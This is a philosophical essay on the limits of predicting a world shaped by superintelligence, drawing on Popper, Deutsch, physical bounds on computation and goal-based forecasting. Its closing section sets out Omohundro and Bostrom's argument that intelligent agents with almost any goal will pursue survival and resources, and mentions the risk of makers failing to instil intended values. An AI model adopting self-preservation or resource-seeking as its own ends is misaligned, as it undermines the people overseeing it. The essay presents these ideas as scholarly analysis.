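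MacIntyre's example of the wheel suits the argument unusually well because anyone who can fully describe a wheel can more or less make one, which isn't true of most inventions. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build a set. The four technologies in dispute are more like television. People have been describing mind uploading for decades, for example, but nobody can do it. MacIntyre's example therefore applies to the discoveries that would make these technologies work, and to whatever people or machines went on to learn with them, but it doesn't show that the technologies themselves would surprise anyone.

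### Can a predictor predict itself?

Popper's proof is that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He developed it in two papers on indeterminism in 1950 and published a longer treatment in *The Open Universe* (1982). He also applied it to societies, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

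Suppose the staff of a laboratory want to know today what they will discover next year. If they work out the discovery by thinking about the problem, they have made it today. They could instead try to calculate their own behaviour from the laws of physics, but they would need a complete description of the laboratory, including the calculation itself. Each step of the calculation would add to what they had to describe, so they would never finish.

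In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) find three arguments in Popper's 1950 papers. Two resemble the diarist's problem: a predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and it cannot hold enough information about itself. They regard these as limits on what a predictor can measure and store, and they wanted a result that would hold for a predictor without such limits. Popper's other argument uses the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Popper imagined asking a computer today whether it will be able to say tomorrow if the information it then holds is consistent. The computer won't be able to settle that question tomorrow, and Popper argued that it therefore cannot settle today whether it will be able to. Rummens and Cuypers reply that somebody could build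 a better predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which it could predict.

They prefer a simpler argument, which they rebuilt from work of the 1960s and 1970s. A predictor must write 0 or 1 on a slip of paper to forecast which number a chooser will pick. The chooser reads the slip and always picks the other number. If P is the prediction and A the choice, the predictor needs P = A, but the chooser makes A = not-P. A correct prediction would require P = not-P, which is impossible however much the predictor knows and however fast it calculates. The chooser doesn't need free will, because a very short computer program could do the same, and everything in the story obeys physical law. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it gets stuck, everybody, including the predictor, can see that the chooser will pick 1, but writing 1 on the slip instead would make the chooser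 pick 0.

This argument does not apply to an observer outside the universe, whose predictions are not events inside it. Rummens and Cuypers say that if the universe is deterministic, such an observer could in principle predict everything. Takács disagrees, arguing that an all-knowing predictor cannot exist "even in a Platonic sense" because an agent cannot predict itself. That seems a good reason to deny that anyone inside the universe could be all-knowing, but it is a weaker reason to deny it of a spectator who never interferes, who would be predicting us, not itself.

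Popper's limit applies to a society forecasting discoveries that would be new to it. Although every forecaster is inside the universe, forecasters are often outside the group whose knowledge they are predicting. A teacher can say fairly exactly what a class will know by the end of term. Visitors from a planet with nuclear power, watching the Earth in 1900, might have predicted that physicists here would soon discover it too. Similarly, a superintelligence might foresee much of what humans were about to find out and still be unable to foresee its own discoveries.

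To predict a discovery from physics alone, an observer who didn't already have the knowledge would probably have to simulate the scientists in enough detail to reproduce their reasoning. The observer would then learn of the discovery before the real scientists made it, but only because the simulated ones had already made it. As in MacIntyre's example of the wheel, predicting the discovery would involve making it.

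The biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the *London Review of Books* in 1983, accepted that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He rejected Popper's later views on human freedom, in which something immaterial can make a nerve cell fire, but the argument about knowledge does not depend on those views.

The contrary chooser has counterparts in history. As McDonough points out, capitalists could read Marx's account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices to prevent it. But a published forecast is proved wrong in this way only if its readers want to defy it and are able to. Chip companies planned their work around Moore's law, which probably helped it stay true for so long.

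### True by definition

Some readers believe Popper ruled out every forecast. The commentator Samuel Brittan, quoted on Routledge's page for the book, wrote in 2005 that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", because the future depends on knowledge that by definition we don't have today.

The Mises Wire article objects to the words "by definition". If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now, but the definition doesn't establish that there will be any such knowledge, or that it will matter. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that the next century will bring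 knowledge nobody anticipated, and denies only that Popper proved this by logic.

McDonough quotes Popper as saying that we cannot "know" today what we shall only know tomorrow, which is a tautology. Popper wrote "anticipate", so his claim could be false, because people can anticipate something before they know it. The objection is therefore stronger against McDonough's wording than against Popper's.

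Scientists sometimes predict discoveries in detail. In the 1840s the astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately calculated where an unseen planet should be to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and Johann Galle found Neptune very close to that position in 1846. In 1964 Peter Higgs and several other physicists proposed a field that gives some particles their mass, and Higgs pointed out that the field should have a particle of its own. When experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the particle in 2012, physicists had already predicted nearly all its properties except its mass. They had also calculated that if the particle did not exist, something else new had to appear at energies CERN's collider could reach, because otherwise their equations gave probabilities greater than one. So they could predict a discovery without being sure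 what it would be. They had worked out where to look from the failure of a theory, which Hut treats as a sign that the theory has reached its limits.

A follower of Popper would reply that the new knowledge arrived in 1964, when physicists thought of the particle, and that the experiment only tested it. Nobody in 1950 could have predicted the idea. It is easy to imagine afterwards that someone could have guessed it, but recorded forecasts of this kind are hard to find. But the reply narrows the claim considerably, because it now covers only ideas that nobody has yet had.

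Critics also dispute Popper's portrait of his opponents. The philosopher Herbert Marcuse, in *Historical Laws* (1959), complained that Popper had defined historicism selectively enough to link it with totalitarianism. Daniel Little, in *Revisiting Popper* (2009), thinks that Popper misread Marx, whose work Little sees as a mixture of sociology, economics and history. But he agrees with Popper that no general theory in sociology or economics can predict large historical change. That judgement could be correct even if Popper's proof fails. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, argues that Popper's critique "overshoots its goal" and considers which forms of long-range prediction remain possible.

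### Deutsch's version

David Deutsch extends Popper's argument and combines it with his claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* that anything physical law does not forbid can be achieved by someone with the right knowledge. He reasons that if no amount of knowledge could ever bring about some change to the world, its impossibility would be a testable regularity in nature. Laws of physics describe such regularities, so a law would forbid the change.

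Much of this argument's strength comes from the phrase "the right knowledge", which covers whatever turns out to be necessary. It leaves open how long the knowledge would take to find, what using it would cost and whether anyone will find it. Deutsch accepts this about ageing. In the interview *Against Bayesianism*, Joe Walker asked him about a passage in the book that seemed to promise immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch replied that if he had presented it as a forecast, he had been wrong to. His claim was that no known law limits the length of human life, and that people die of physical faults they could undo if they knew how. He allowed that there might be some deep obstacle nobody has discovered.

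Deutsch also believes that physics is deterministic. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he told John Horgan that there are no gaps in physical law for free will to act in. Yet he thinks people constantly create things that the laws of motion and the initial state of the universe do not explain, because "explanation is not the same as prediction". He therefore accepts that the four technologies would obey physical law, but denies that this lets anyone foresee what people will know.

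His usual example is energy. In 1900 physicists had only recently discovered radioactivity and did not know that it could supply power, so nobody forecasting the twentieth century's energy would have included nuclear reactors. The date matters because within a few years Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had shown that radioactive atoms hold enormous stores of energy, and in 1914 H. G. Wells published *The World Set Free*, a novel featuring atomic power and atomic bombs. Wells did not know how a reactor would work, but nearly thirty years before anyone built one, he foresaw roughly what atomic energy would be used for, which a forecaster in 1900 could hardly have done.

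Deutsch distinguishes reasonable forecasts, which he calls predictions, from unreasonable ones, which he calls prophecies. A prediction follows from a good explanation, meaning one that is hard to change while still accounting for the facts. A prophecy claims to know something that depends on knowledge nobody has yet created. He told Walker that he admired an argument in Jules Verne's *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas*, written when nobody knew whether there was land at the South Pole. Verne reasoned that icebergs come from glaciers, that glaciers form on land, and that the southern seas have far more icebergs than the northern ones, so there must be a southern continent. The forecasts that Neptune and the Higgs boson existed would also count as predictions.

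The distinction is harder to apply to human affairs. Deutsch says that even the orbit of Mars depends on knowledge, since people might one day learn how to move the planet and choose to. He still thinks we can predict the orbit, because moving Mars would take extreme changes in the human condition. That is sensible, but it is also a judgement about how far and how fast knowledge is likely to grow. He also praises a book in which the dissident Andrei Amalrik predicted that the Soviet Union would not survive until 1984 and gave reasons why the system could not last. It ended in 1991, but not through the war with China that Amalrik had expected, so his explanation was only partly right. Still, he was predicting a large historical change, which is impossible on a strict reading of Popper.

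### Putting a number on the unknown

Deutsch objects particularly to probabilities for futures that depend on new knowledge. Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a one in six chance that an existential catastrophe will destroy humanity's long-term potential within a hundred years. Ord presents the figure as a rough order of magnitude. Deutsch said people should not use such numbers at all unless they come from a good explanation. Astronomers can calculate the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years because they know how those rocks move. He said nobody knows the chance for objects from elsewhere in the galaxy.

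Deutsch makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls are white and do some good, but a black one would destroy civilisation, so people who keep drawing will eventually be ruined. Deutsch answers that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge helps people to defend themselves against dangers they haven't met yet. If he is right, nobody can calculate the risk from a fixed proportion of black balls. But some discoveries might add black balls, and his answer doesn't show which effect is larger.

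A complete ban on probabilities seems too strong. In a forecasting tournament that began in 2011, volunteers recruited by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues gave probabilities for political and economic events, usually less than a year ahead, and the best of them did much better than guessing. Those events depended on human decisions and sometimes on new information, but few depended on a radically new idea. Forecasters can also practise on many short-term questions, whereas a given century happens only once. Deutsch's objection has more force for forecasts that long, because a forecaster cannot list ideas that nobody has had. People who must decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster still have to weigh it against other dangers, even if they don't give it a probability.

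### Does ignorance make people gloomy?

In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson said that the more important laws of physics had all been discovered. He thought the chance that new discoveries would ever replace them was "exceedingly remote", and expected future progress to come in the sixth decimal place of measurements. Quantum theory and then special relativity followed within eleven years. Deutsch regards Michelson's claim as prophecy, because he was judging the future of physics by the physics of 1894, from which he could not know what would replace it. Michelson had never conceived of relativity, so he could not have judged it unlikely. Yet seven years earlier he had helped to run an experiment whose result relativity would later explain, a search for the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium in which physicists thought light travelled.

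Deutsch concludes that prophecy creates a bias towards pessimism. This looks inconsistent, because if the future is unknowable, it is unclear how he could know that forecasts of it are wrong in a particular direction. Anyone who did know could remove the bias by allowing enough probability for an unknown invention that solves the problem.

Deutsch replies that the method itself biases predictions toward pessimism. People who imagine the future with today's knowledge can see today's problems but not the solutions that nobody has found yet. This answers the charge of inconsistency, because a person can know that a list is incomplete without knowing what is missing. But it doesn't show that the bias is toward pessimism, because the same method also leaves out new problems. Somebody in 1900 who failed to foresee nuclear power would also have failed to foresee nuclear weapons. Deutsch's conclusion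 requires a further assumption, that new knowledge solves more problems than it creates. He may well be right, but that is a substantial claim about the future.

His own account of past forecasts doesn't fit the bias very well either. He told Walker that people speculating in the nineteenth century were more likely to overestimate progress than to underestimate it, and he attributed twentieth-century pessimism to a change in the intellectual climate. People in both centuries lacked the next century's knowledge, so that lack cannot by itself explain why only the first group was hopeful.

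### What people can still predict

Popper accepted that some social prediction is possible. In the same preface, he says that economists, for example, can test their theories by predicting that certain developments will happen under certain conditions. His refutation applies to history only "to the extent to which" the growth of knowledge may influence it, so how much prediction it rules out depends on the question being asked.

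The rate of success in research can sometimes be predicted even when individual results cannot. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. The result of each trial is future knowledge, and nobody can say today which drugs will succeed, but a company with a hundred candidates can plan for about ten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Popper's warning that a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change, so it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. Von Foerster's population curve failed for this reason. The one-in-ten figure could fail in the same way if someone found a much better method of choosing which drugs to test.

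Other questions concern what future inventions will be unable to do. Popper's own philosophy of science suggests that some of these can be answered, because he held that every scientific law forbids something. His example was the conservation of energy, which amounts to saying that there is no perpetual motion machine. That covers machines nobody has thought of, so we can know something about every future engine without knowing how it will work. The law could turn out to be wrong, but an inventor would have to overturn well-tested physics to build such a machine.

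Conditional models are also compatible with this claim, because they assume a discovery instead of predicting it. They can still be wrong, as Deutsch's energy example shows. Someone in 1900 who had somehow learned that nuclear power was coming might have concluded that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air, because people would have much less use for coal and oil by the middle of the century. To avoid this mistake, the forecaster would also have needed to foresee the environmental movement, which Deutsch blames for turning people against nuclear power. The forecaster could have correctly estimated how much coal a reactor would save but greatly overestimated how many reactors people would build.

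## The limits physical law sets on any technology

In the 1998 debate about Vinge's singularity, Michael Nielsen argued that people could find many more limits like the impossibility of perpetual motion machines, and use them to predict something about a world run by machines smarter than they are.

Nielsen thought Vinge's position combined three hypotheses. The dominant AI hypothesis is that machines will, within a few decades, dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered. The incomprehensibility hypothesis is that nobody can make predictions beyond that point. The defeatist hypothesis is that new technology will make possible anything the laws of physics allow, so it is pointless to try to predict what will happen. Nielsen doubted that machines would dominate, because they might not compete with us for the same things. He pointed out that humans and bacteria could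 both be called the dominant species on Earth. He found the other two hypotheses far too pessimistic, even if machines did take over.

Nielsen required only that a prediction make some futures more probable than others. People could do this before the American election of 1996, when Bill Clinton was very likely, but not certain, to beat Bob Dole. Showing that something is impossible is an extreme case, because it reduces one probability to almost nothing. Even someone who agrees with Deutsch that people can achieve whatever physical law doesn't forbid still has to find out what it forbids. Nielsen thought people understood this rather badly.

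### Limits hidden in known laws

Special relativity implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past. Nobody has seen any sign that this is possible, so Nielsen thought that even a dominant AI very probably couldn't do it.

In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. A particle can be in a state |0⟩, a state |1⟩ or a combination such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2, and a machine acts on a combination by acting on each part and adding the results. Suppose a machine copies |0⟩ to give |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ to give |1⟩|1⟩. From the combination it must then produce (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. But two copies of the combination would be (|0⟩ + |1⟩)(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/2, which also contains |0⟩|1⟩ and |1⟩|0⟩, so the machine has not copied it. Physicists had known everything this proof needs since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that even people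 with a complete theory of physics might still have much work to do to find out what it rules out.

The result could matter for mind uploading. If a mind depended on the exact quantum state of its brain, nobody could copy it, though it might still be possible to move it. Most people who study uploading expect a much coarser description to be enough, in which case the limit wouldn't apply.

Nielsen also used a computer science problem called Succinct Circuit Value, in which the task is to find the output of a network of logic gates. This is easy given the whole network, because the solver can work through it gate by gate. But the solver gets only a short recipe for the network, and a recipe of a few hundred symbols can describe more gates than there are atoms in the visible universe. Computer scientists have proved that on an ordinary computer, the work must grow explosively as the recipes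 get longer. Nielsen said the proof covered quantum computers too. No one had shown that, though nearly all specialists believe quantum computers face the same limit.

### The cost of erasing a bit

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, 2000), Seth Lloyd argues that a few constants of nature are enough to reveal a great deal about the limits of computers that nobody has designed. He acknowledges that looking for such limits may seem futile.

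One such limit concerns energy. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer considered what happens when a computer erases a bit, the choice between a 0 and a 1. The computer sets the bit to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible starting states end up as one. The basic laws of physics never merge two different states of an isolated system, so the difference must survive outside the bit, usually in the random motion of nearby molecules. This raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At temperature T, the computer must therefore give off heat of at least kT ln 2. At 300 K, about room temperature, that comes to

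(1.38 × 10⁻²³) × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

for each bit. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) puts the power of the human brain at about 20 watts. On that much power, a machine at room temperature could erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, whoever had designed it.

The bound depends on the temperature of the surroundings. At 3 K, about the temperature of deep space, erasing a bit could take a hundredth of the energy it takes at room temperature, but on Earth refrigeration would use up the energy saved. A computer can reach the bound only by working infinitely slowly, and *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) notes that any computation that finishes in finite time must use more energy.

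A more important way around the limit is to avoid erasing anything. An ordinary AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so a 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. The Toffoli gate has three inputs and three outputs. It leaves the first two bits unchanged and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the original inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any calculation with reversible steps like these, so in principle it need not give off any heat.

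Real machines make mistakes, however, and correcting a mistake means erasing the information about what went wrong. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, calculate that if each step goes wrong with a small probability ε, the machine has to erase roughly ε log(1/ε) bits per step. With one error in a billion steps, this takes about one thirty-millionth of the energy needed to erase a bit at every step. The energy needed is never zero, so a long enough calculation always requires a supply of it.

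### How much a kilogram could calculate

Energy also limits speed. To flip a bit, a physical system has to reach a new state that a measurement can reliably distinguish from the old one. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that this takes a minimum time, and *Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short derivation. Suppose a system has possible energies Eₙ, counted from the lowest, with probabilities pₙ. Quantum mechanics makes the new state perfectly distinguishable from the old one after a time t only if the sums Σpₙ cos(Eₙt/ħ) and Σpₙ sin(Eₙt/ħ) are both zero, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For any x from zero upwards,

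cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x).

If we set x = Eₙt/ħ and average over all the energies, the cosine and sine terms vanish, which leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/πħ, where E is the average energy. So t can't be less than πħ/2E.

Lloyd calculated this limit for a one-kilogram computer that uses all its energy (E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules) to flip bits. It could perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second, which is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰. Sharing the energy among more gates doesn't raise the total, because each gate then runs more slowly. For comparison, Reilly and Lloyd estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 10²¹ operations a second.

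Such a computer would be impractical. To use all its memory as well, it would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors, even if it made only one in ten billion operations, would require it to take in and give off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

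Margolus and Levitin's theorem limits how often a system can reach a state completely distinguishable from its previous one. This limits computing speed only if each operation requires such a change, as Lloyd assumed. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum computer whose operations don't. Its state is spread over many stages of the calculation at once, like a broad wave moving along a line. Each small movement of the wave advances the calculation, but the new state overlaps heavily with the old one, so the computer can complete any number of steps while passing through about three distinguishable states. Jordan concludes that energy alone sets no limit on speed. To derive a limit, physicists must also assume limits on how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel.

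### Why a fast mind has to be small

The speed of light is a limit engineers already have to work around. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that light in a vacuum travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of a leading AI chip. A signal takes at least 2R/c to cross a machine of radius R, where c is the speed of light. In Lloyd's one-litre computer, an average bit flips about ten billion times before a signal can cross it.

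The same reasoning applies to minds. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so a signal takes around 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. If a mind ran a million times faster and the delay between its parts stayed the same relative to its speed of thought, a signal would have to cross it in 1.5 nanoseconds. Light travels about 45 centimetres in that time, so the mind could be no wider than that. If it filled the Earth, a signal sent straight through the planet would take 42 milliseconds, which the mind would experience as almost twelve hours.

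A designer can partly avoid the problem of signal delay by keeping copies of the same knowledge in many places, or by choosing work that splits into independent pieces. The parts then rarely need to communicate, but the whole is more like a society than a single mind. Shrinking the machine creates a different problem, because the heat it produces depends on its volume and has to escape through its surface. So nobody can say what a superintelligence would think about, but unless relativity is wrong, it couldn't be enormous, extremely fast and closely unified all at once.

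### Whether a bomb could set fire to the air

The best historical test of this kind of reasoning came during the Second World War, when physicists working on the atomic bomb realised that it might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. If those reactions released enough energy to set off others, they could spread through the entire atmosphere. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. No such explosion had ever happened, so nobody could judge the risk from past cases.

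Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a secret report in August 1946, but the Los Alamos physicists had reached the same conclusion before the first explosions a year earlier. The report compared how fast hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose it, because the fire can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. The reactions heat the nuclei, the nuclei pass energy to the electrons, and the electrons radiate it away as light. Air is so transparent that most of this light escapes without heating the air nearby.

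Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so the three assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They supposed that two nuclei would react whenever they touched, that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts, and that all of this energy would stay where it could heat the air. Even then, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter and reached a low of about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees. No bomb then under consideration could have heated the air nearly that much. It would take bombs with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. With a fireball that large, the escaping light would also collide with hot electrons and carry off still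 more energy.

The assumptions exaggerated the danger, so the factor of 1.6 is more reassuring than it sounds for a risk to the whole world. The three still admitted that the air might burn in some less simple way they hadn't considered, and that even a fire that stopped within a few hundred metres might spread disastrous amounts of radioactivity. They called for more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

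Before an underwater nuclear test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate, doubted that anyone could tell whether it would ignite the ocean. He warned that even the best human minds lack the imagination to foresee what happens far into new territory. His view is close to the strong unknowability claim, though it doesn't involve superhuman minds. Bridgman admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, and the test went ahead without igniting the ocean. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood calculated that ignition would require a bomb of 20 million megatons and oceans with twenty times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as they have. The largest bomb ever exploded was about 50 megatons.

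Our survival is weaker evidence for the calculation than it seems, because if the calculation had been wrong, nobody would be alive to notice. Later physics is better evidence. The three also needed only a bound, so they could assume the worst case for anything they didn't know. People who need an exact answer can't do that. For example, in 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react.

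Physics was much less help in predicting what governments would do with the bomb. In October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the danger of a hydrogen bomb lay in human behaviour rather than in its physical nature. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, thought the Soviet Union might need twenty years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow declared it a certainty that some nuclear weapons would go off within ten years if the arms race continued. It continued, but no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck correctly predicted an arms race. It based this partly on science, since other countries could discover the same facts about nuclear energy, but it also had to judge how governments would respond to those facts.

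### How much the limits leave open

The limits on computing are so far beyond present technology that they may seem to exclude nothing of interest. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* describes bounds on the scale of Landauer's as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware". Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation*, report that modern computers use about a billion times Landauer's minimum energy. Reilly and Lloyd's figures for a single transistor imply a factor of only tens of thousands, but fetching a bit from memory takes far more energy than switching a transistor. Even the smaller gap could leave room for everything that people hope or fear from superintelligence.

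More specific assumptions give tighter limits. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) notes that Landauer's bound leaves out the physics of semiconductor switching, so the practical minimum for ordinary chips is higher. Ho and colleagues added up the energy that such chips lose in their transistors, in their wires and through leakage. Their central estimate is that these chips could become about 200 times more efficient than those of 2023. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has for graphics chips, they will reach that limit in the mid-2040s. The estimate is uncertain and does not cover reversible designs, which could exceed the limit, but the limit is close enough to matter to someone planning a data centre.

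Even the loosest limits rule out endless growth. If the world's computing power doubled every two years from 10²¹ operations a second, it would take about 360 years to exceed what Lloyd's formula allows for a computer with the mass of the Earth. Jordan's loophole might delay that date, but no finite amount of matter could sustain the doublings forever. We can't tell from the limit when growth will slow, and the cause may be much more ordinary, as it was with world population. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist who also took part in the 1998 debate, expected glitches and failures of power to interrupt any runaway progress well before it became infinite.

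Nielsen doubted that the limits would help us much to predict how social, political and economic institutions would develop. People find that hard to predict even in their own society. But the limits do rule out a few arrangements. A message to Mars takes between 3 and 22 minutes, and one to the nearest star takes over four years, so no government on Earth could manage a colony at that star from day to day, however intelligent its officials were. The speed of light gives no reason to expect that the colonists would be free rather than bound by rules someone had built into their machines before they left, or the reverse.

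Present physics may also be incomplete. Lloyd notes that nobody has a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics, so he can't be certain how a computer would behave if it were compressed almost into a black hole. Michelson's confidence in the physics of 1894 is a warning against assuming that everything important is already known. But new theories have to agree with the old ones wherever experiments have confirmed the old ones. Perpetual motion machines remained impossible even after relativity and quantum theory replaced much of what Michelson believed. The limits on energy and signals at ordinary temperatures are therefore much less likely to be overturned than Lloyd's conclusions about matter in extreme conditions.

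Physicists have more often gone wrong by reading too much into a correct law. In the late 1940s John von Neumann suggested that every logical operation must give off heat. Landauer later found that only irreversible operations must. Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a limit on computing from the uncertainty principle, but *Quantum speed limits* (2017) reports that other physicists have widely disputed his reasoning. Lloyd's speed limit depended on assumptions that Jordan could remove. So Vinge had some basis for suspecting that some apparent barriers are misconceptions, and a superintelligence might well find more of these misconceptions than we have.

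## Predicting outcomes from what agents want

Physics limits what a superintelligence could do but doesn't determine which of those things it would choose. Several AI theorists think people can also predict much of what it would choose if they know what it wants.

The strong claim of the event horizon school is that no one can predict the future after smarter-than-human intelligence arrives. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute post that sorted the schools illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It gives the school's argument that you must play at Deep Blue's level to know where Deep Blue will move. Yudkowsky agrees that predicting the moves takes that level of skill, but not that predicting the result does.

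### Moves and results

A spectator who could predict each of Kasparov's moves could play those moves at another board and do as well as Kasparov. So a weaker player can't reliably predict a stronger one's moves just by thinking about the position. Yampolskiy (2019) uses the same reasoning in *Unpredictability of AI* to argue that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. Deep Blue's engineers could have found out most of its moves by running a second copy, but this method doesn't work for a machine that hasn't been built yet.

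Predicting the result takes much less skill. Chess organisations rate players with a formula that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating is d points higher than the other's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Someone who doesn't know how the pieces move can look up two ratings and forecast that the stronger player will take about nine points from ten games.

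Yudkowsky explains in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) why such forecasts are possible. He imagines Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, so in any position he would guess the same move for either. His belief that Kasparov is better amounts to a prediction that the game will end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won. He can predict this because he knows Kasparov is trying to win and thinks him good enough to do it. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn and still be sure of arriving. The visitor needs to know only that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the roads, not where in the city they started.

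Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* contrasts a skilled chess player's unpredictability with that of dice. Suppose an observer assigns well-calibrated probabilities to Kasparov's possible moves, and a device then takes his place and picks moves at random with those probabilities. The device would surprise the observer as often as Kasparov would, but it would soon lose.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that a pinball's path, like Kasparov's chess moves, is hard to predict, yet everyone knows the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another reader answered that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the ball ends up. Predicting that Kasparov will win takes more than the probabilities of each of his moves, because an observer also has to know that he is trying to win.

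Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the temperature of the room without knowing when the heating will come on. Predicting outcomes from goals is ordinary, but it has limits. If somebody leaves the windows open in a hard winter, the heating can't keep up and the setting no longer predicts the temperature.

Forecasters also trust Kasparov because of his record, which his rating summarises. Nobody has such a record for a superintelligence, and even a perfect record at chess wouldn't show how well a player could run a country. The formula also assumes that both players want to win. Its prediction would be badly wrong for a game between Kasparov and a child he wanted to encourage.

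### Bostrom's tracks

Bostrom had already applied this kind of reasoning to the whole future in the 1998 debate. He expected a superintelligence to colonise space in every direction at a large fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, it would cover our galaxy in roughly 150,000 years. He also expected economic rationality to predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences, though he suspected such competition might not happen.

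Bostrom's most ambitious proposal was the track hypothesis. People will build the superintelligence, so they can influence its values, and its technology will let it reshape the world to suit those values. He supposed that the only plausible candidates for its values were the few that many of the most influential people would hold when it arrived. Some arrangement of matter satisfies each of these values as fully as possible. He expected that once events were on a track towards one of these arrangements, they would continue until they reached it, so a forecaster would mainly need to know which value the superintelligence would have.

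Bostrom saw that this might still leave a lot unknown. Someone might know that a superintelligence would fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible, but be unable to work out what that universe would look like or imagine how it would feel. The hypothesis also assumes that one value wins outright and never changes, whereas in human politics people compromise and later change their minds.

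The colonisation forecast can be partly checked. If nearly every superintelligence spread like this, and other civilisations in our part of the universe had built one long ago, one should have reached us by now. Vinge suggested such civilisations might be too strange for us to interact with. Bostrom disagreed, so he needed another explanation for why none has, such as hardly any civilisation getting that far.

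In 1998 Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have its makers' values unless they made a serious mistake. He could imagine one that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches, but not why anybody would build it. By 2014, in his book *Superintelligence*, he was much more worried that its makers would fail to give it the values they intended. If they failed, a forecaster could no longer infer the machine's values from its makers' values.

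### Means that suit almost any end

A forecaster who doesn't know an agent's goal can look for steps that would help with almost any goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that there are such steps, and Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal.
2. An intelligent agent does what it expects will further its goal.
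3. Some things, such as survival and resources, further almost any goal.
4. So most intelligent agents will pursue those things, whatever else they want.

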